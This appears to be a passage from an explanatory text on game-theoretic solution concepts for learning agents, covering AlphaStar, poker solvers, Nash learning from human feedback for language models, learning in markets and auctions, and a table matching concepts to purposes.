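DeepMind's AlphaStar trained a population of agents on a large scale. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Its main agents trained against themselves and past versions, and played more often against opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the rest. The design borrows from fictitious play, in which average strategies converge in two-player zero-sum games. That theorem assumes exact best responses, which neural networks do not provide in a game of this size. The evidence that AlphaStar played well therefore came from its results against people and against the population.

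### Poker

Two-player poker is zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns in each position. Most poker solvers use counterfactual regret minimisation, which records regret separately for each decision a player may face. They deploy the average strategy because the theorem about low regret applies to it. If a neural network stores the regrets, its approximation errors prevent the bound on the average strategy's exploitability from tending to zero.

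Practice does not always follow the theorem. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues reported that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a simple form of poker, with a strategy that loses at most about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against a perfect opponent. They used the current strategy instead of the average because they had noticed that the current strategy's exploitability also fell towards zero. They could rely on this because they computed the exploitability of the final strategy. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, had neither the theorem nor a computed exploitability to support it. With six players, low regret does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy would not guarantee a good result.

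### Training language models on preferences

Developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Scores always produce a ranking, but a group's preferences can be cyclic. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

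Suppose people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A standard reward model, fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, gives A the highest score because A wins the most comparisons. A model that maximises this score always answers A, even though people prefer C to A. Without B, the reward model would rank C first. Garrido-Merchán points out that every method of combining several people's rankings violates some reasonable requirement, and that a single score violates the requirement that the order of two answers should not depend on a third.

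An alternative is to treat the choice as a zero-sum game. Two players each submit an answer, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. In the example, the equilibrium strategy is to submit A and B with probability 1/4 each and C with probability 1/2. This strategy wins exactly half of the time against any answer.

| Opponent's answer | Mixture's chance of winning with A, B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|
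| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Munos and colleagues proposed this approach for language models in 2023 under the name Nash learning from human feedback. It relies on the guarantee for deployed strategies in zero-sum games, which here means that no other model would win more than half of its comparisons against the deployed one. Averaging the parameters of many language models does not average their answers, so methods that make the current strategy converge are attractive here. Such methods commonly pull the model towards a reference model, which shifts the equilibrium as the magnet does in magnetic mirror descent.

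The guarantee covers how often an answer wins, not by how much. It holds for the learned model of people's choices, which may differ from the choices they would actually make.

### Markets of learning agents

Programs that set prices or bid for advertisements usually receive data only on their own profit, not on their rivals' costs. They cannot calculate an equilibrium in advance, so whether the market reaches one depends on learning. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) argue in *Agentic Markets* that researchers should check convergence separately for each type of market, because no learning rule can be expected to converge in every game.

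Some markets pass the check. Suppose two firms choose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, production costs nothing, and the price is $1-x_1-x_2$. Firm 1's profit is $x_1(1-x_1-x_2)$, and its slope in $x_1$ is $1-2x_1-x_2$. The game is strongly monotone, and the only equilibrium has both firms producing 1/3. If they start at 0.1 and 0.6 and take gradient steps of size 0.2, they move to 0.14 and 0.54. Each step multiplies the gap between the quantities by 0.8 and the error in their total by 0.4, so the firms have a step-wise guarantee that they get closer to equilibrium.

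Auctions are harder because a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win, so profits jump and gradients do not exist everywhere. Bichler and colleagues suggest allowing only finitely many bids and studying mixed strategies, but the equilibria then often lie at the edge of the strategy space, where the standard Lyapunov theory for smooth, unconstrained systems does not apply directly.

A useful prediction may be possible even if play never settles. Let $C(s)$ be the total cost of all players at the outcome $s$, and let $C_{\min}$ be the lowest total that any outcome gives. Now work out what each player would pay if it alone switched from $s$ to its part of that cheapest outcome, and call the sum of these costs $D(s)$. Roughgarden calls a game smooth if two numbers $\lambda>0$ and $\mu<1$ exist with which every outcome satisfies

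$$D(s)\;\le\;\lambda\,C_{\min}+\mu\,C(s)$$

If the players' average regrets vanish, their average total cost $\bar C$ is in the long run at most the average of $D(s)$. This gives $\bar C\le\lambda C_{\min}+\mu\bar C$, and therefore

$$\bar C\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C_{\min}$$

When each road's delay grows linearly with the number of drivers using it, $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$, so the total delay of selfish learners, averaged over time, is at most 2.5 times the minimum possible. This bound holds whether play converges, cycles or is chaotic.

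Low regret is not enough to predict prices if the programs remember the past. In the market with two firms, each earns 1/9 at equilibrium, but each could earn 1/8 if both produced only 1/4. In simulations published in 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs that could react to the previous round's prices usually learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. An equilibrium between strategies for the repeated game can predict this behaviour, but the equilibrium of a single round does not.

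The rules of a market can also matter more than the learning. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents who take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks by a factor $\delta$ after every rejection. The proposer must offer the other agent what it could get by refusing and proposing next. If the proposer's share is $\sigma$, that offer is $\delta\sigma$, so $\sigma=1-\delta\sigma$ and $\sigma=1/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta=0.9$, the first proposer gets 52.6%. When language models negotiate in ordinary language, nobody can list every possible strategy. Researchers can calculate an equilibrium among a sample of prompts, but they do not know how much they can infer from it about the full game.

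### Matching the concept to the purpose

Sun and colleagues emphasise that convergence guarantees are specific to a learning rule and a class of games, and in their experiments no standard rule was best in every game they tested. Choosing a solution concept therefore requires specifying both the purpose and the class of games.

| Purpose | Concept | Kind of guarantee | Class of games |
|---|---|---|---|
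| Deploy a strategy against unknown opponents | Nash equilibrium | at least the game's value on average, however the strategy was found | two-player zero-sum |
| Find that strategy by self-play | Nash equilibrium | time-average for no-regret rules; pointwise convergence for some modified updates | two-player zero-sum |
| Deploy a learning rule among rival designers | learning equilibrium | no designer gains by switching rules | two-player repeated games where players see all actions and payoffs |
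| Coordinate a team | best joint outcome | step-wise rise in the shared payoff, but no guarantee of reaching the best equilibrium | common-interest |
| Predict the average play of independent learners | coarse correlated equilibrium, or correlated equilibrium if swap regret vanishes | time-average | all finite games |
| Predict the path of play | attractors, with sink equilibria as an approximation | set-wise convergence under specified learning rules | all finite games, with the sharpest results for two players |
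| Measure progress in training | exploitability | a number for the current strategies, with no promise about the next step | two-player zero-sum |
| Measure progress in training | largest gain from one fixed action | a number for all play so far | general-sum |
| Measure progress in training | cross-play score | a test of whether separately trained partners can cooperate | common-interest |
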